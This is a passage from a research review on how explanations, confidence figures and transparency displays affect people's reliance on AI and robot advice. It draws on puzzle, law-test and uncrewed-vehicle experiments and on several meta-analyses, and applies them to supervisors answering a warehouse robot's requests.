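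### Puzzles and logical arguments

The best kind of information may depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared explanations with the AI's estimates of how likely each possible answer was to be correct. They used visual puzzles and questions from the entrance test for American law schools.

In one of the puzzle experiments, 27 students answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced that answer. They could change their own answer at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer but did not improve after the explanation or heatmap. Their confidence stayed the same after the AI's answer and rose after the explanation or heatmap.

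In a larger experiment, 100 students worked on ten puzzles each. Twenty worked alone, and the others worked with an AI that was right on six of the ten. The researchers counted a recovery when a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one. Students given written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, and those given probabilities recovered from 37.5%. For a group of 20 students with four wrong AI answers each, those rates equal about 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80.

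The four groups with AI support did not differ significantly in recovery (p = .055) or accuracy, although the difference in recovery looks large. The explanations came from a language model, while the probabilities came from a different program trained on this type of puzzle. The two systems may have made different mistakes, and some mistakes are easier to correct than others. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, so a student who distrusted the AI could still choose wrongly. A low recovery rate therefore does not mean that students accepted all the remaining errors.

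The order reversed for the law school questions, which 80 students answered in four groups. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

| Information with the AI's answer | Agreement with correct answers | Recovery from errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

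Only the students given the AI's own explanations did better than the AI alone. The result for accuracy is convincing for such small groups. The result for recovery is less certain, because the paper gives the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, and one may be a mistake.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can follow a written explanation more easily when the problem is also in words. A student can check each step of an argument against the question, but has to turn a description of shapes back into a picture. The probabilities were also less useful for the law school questions, because the AI often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

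The two tasks differed in their AI systems, their explanations and the quality of their probabilities, so the experiments cannot show which difference caused the reversal. They are still evidence against choosing explanations or confidence figures for a robot on general grounds. A stock comparison is easy to put into words, so a warehouse robot's explanations might work more like those in the argument task than those in the puzzle task, but this would need testing.

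### What the reviews add

Reviews of transparency research are more optimistic than the results of many of these experiments. *Agent Transparency: A Review of Current Theory and Evidence* (Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft, 2020) distinguished between displays that show an agent's basic plan, its reasoning and its confidence. According to Patton and colleagues' summary of the review, showing only the basic plan generally does not improve performance, but showing the reasons often does. Several later studies described here cast doubt on whether this holds for every task.

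van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, also found generally favourable effects. But only six of their studies, or 35%, asked people to respond to proposals, which implies a total of about 17. In most of these six, people judged plans for uncrewed vehicles, and in another they accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart. The rest of the review is less relevant to a supervisor who has to answer a robot's request.

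Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) conducted a meta-analysis, averaging the effects of transparency across separate studies. Pharmer and colleagues describe its effect on accuracy as large in their introduction but small to medium in their discussion. They also mention a medium effect on speed in the introduction and a medium to large effect on compliance in the discussion. By the usual convention, a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations and a large one about 0.8, so the difference between the two accounts of accuracy matters to a designer deciding whether a display is worth building.

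Even a reliable average for accuracy would not show whether transparency helps people reject faulty requests. In the 2024 uncrewed-vehicle experiment, fuller reasoning increased accuracy by 4 percentage points. About 3.75 of those points came from people accepting sound advice more often, and only 0.25 from rejecting faulty advice more often. A meta-analysis that pooled such accuracy results would find a benefit of transparency even though people had barely become better at catching errors. To measure the effect on catching errors, it would need to pool the acceptance rates for sound and faulty advice separately.

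Tatasciore and colleagues also combined the results of their group's uncrewed-vehicle studies. Overall, more transparent displays improved accuracy, shortened decisions, reduced workload and increased trust, although accuracy did not improve in the two newest experiments. Combining studies with nearly identical tasks makes the average more precise, but it cannot show whether the benefit extends to other tasks or to more experienced people.

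According to Pharmer and colleagues, another meta-analysis, by Patton and Wickens (2024), found no significant correlation across studies between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it. Changes in the automation's reliability also had more than twice as large an effect on trust as on dependence. The collision experiments found stronger correlations between trust and compliance, from 0.45 to 0.67, but even the highest leaves more than half the variation in compliance unexplained. A pooled effect on trust is therefore a poor substitute for a pooled effect on compliance.

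The most recent synthesis, *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), is much broader, covering 104 studies of people working with AI, with and without a robot body. Performance was the most common subject, followed by trust and then explainability and transparency. The reviewers recommend transparency that helps people calibrate their reliance without adding to their burden. But they did not formally assess the studies' quality, because the methods varied too much, so their review is better evidence of what researchers have studied than of how well transparency works.

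### What applies to robots

The finding most relevant to a myopic robot is from the uncrewed-vehicle task. Seeing more of the program's reasoning did not help students reject more faulty advice, even though they saw which facts it had used and could look up the ones it had missed. A warehouse robot's disclosure could fail in the same way if supervisors take it as a sign that the robot has thought things through. But the robot's blind spot never changes, so a supervisor has to remember only one place to look, whereas the students had to compare three charts with a map in 25 seconds.

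Refusing a robot can also be harder than refusing an adviser. In the vehicle task, rejecting faulty advice meant choosing the right vehicle. A supervisor who refuses a transfer still has to find the part elsewhere. Correct-rejection rates from two-option tasks may therefore overstate how well supervisors would solve the underlying problem.

In most of these experiments, the students learned after each decision whether they had been right, just as the scout robot's teammates did. A supervisor without that feedback could do worse with the same display.

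Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency has generally improved performance in studies that tested experts, such as soldiers, ship navigators and nuclear plant operators, in more realistic settings. But these experts were often supervising automation and stepping in when necessary, rather than accepting or refusing individual proposals, so the results may be better evidence about reliance than about compliance.

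The software experiments also cover only part of what a robot might disclose. The 2024 vehicle experiment varied reasoning and confidence independently, and found no sign that confidence made the reasoning more useful. Reasoning and confidence both concern the adviser's own analysis. None of the advisers reported on a human colleague's workload, so their results cannot show whether that information would strengthen, weaken or simply add to the effect of a robot's explanation.
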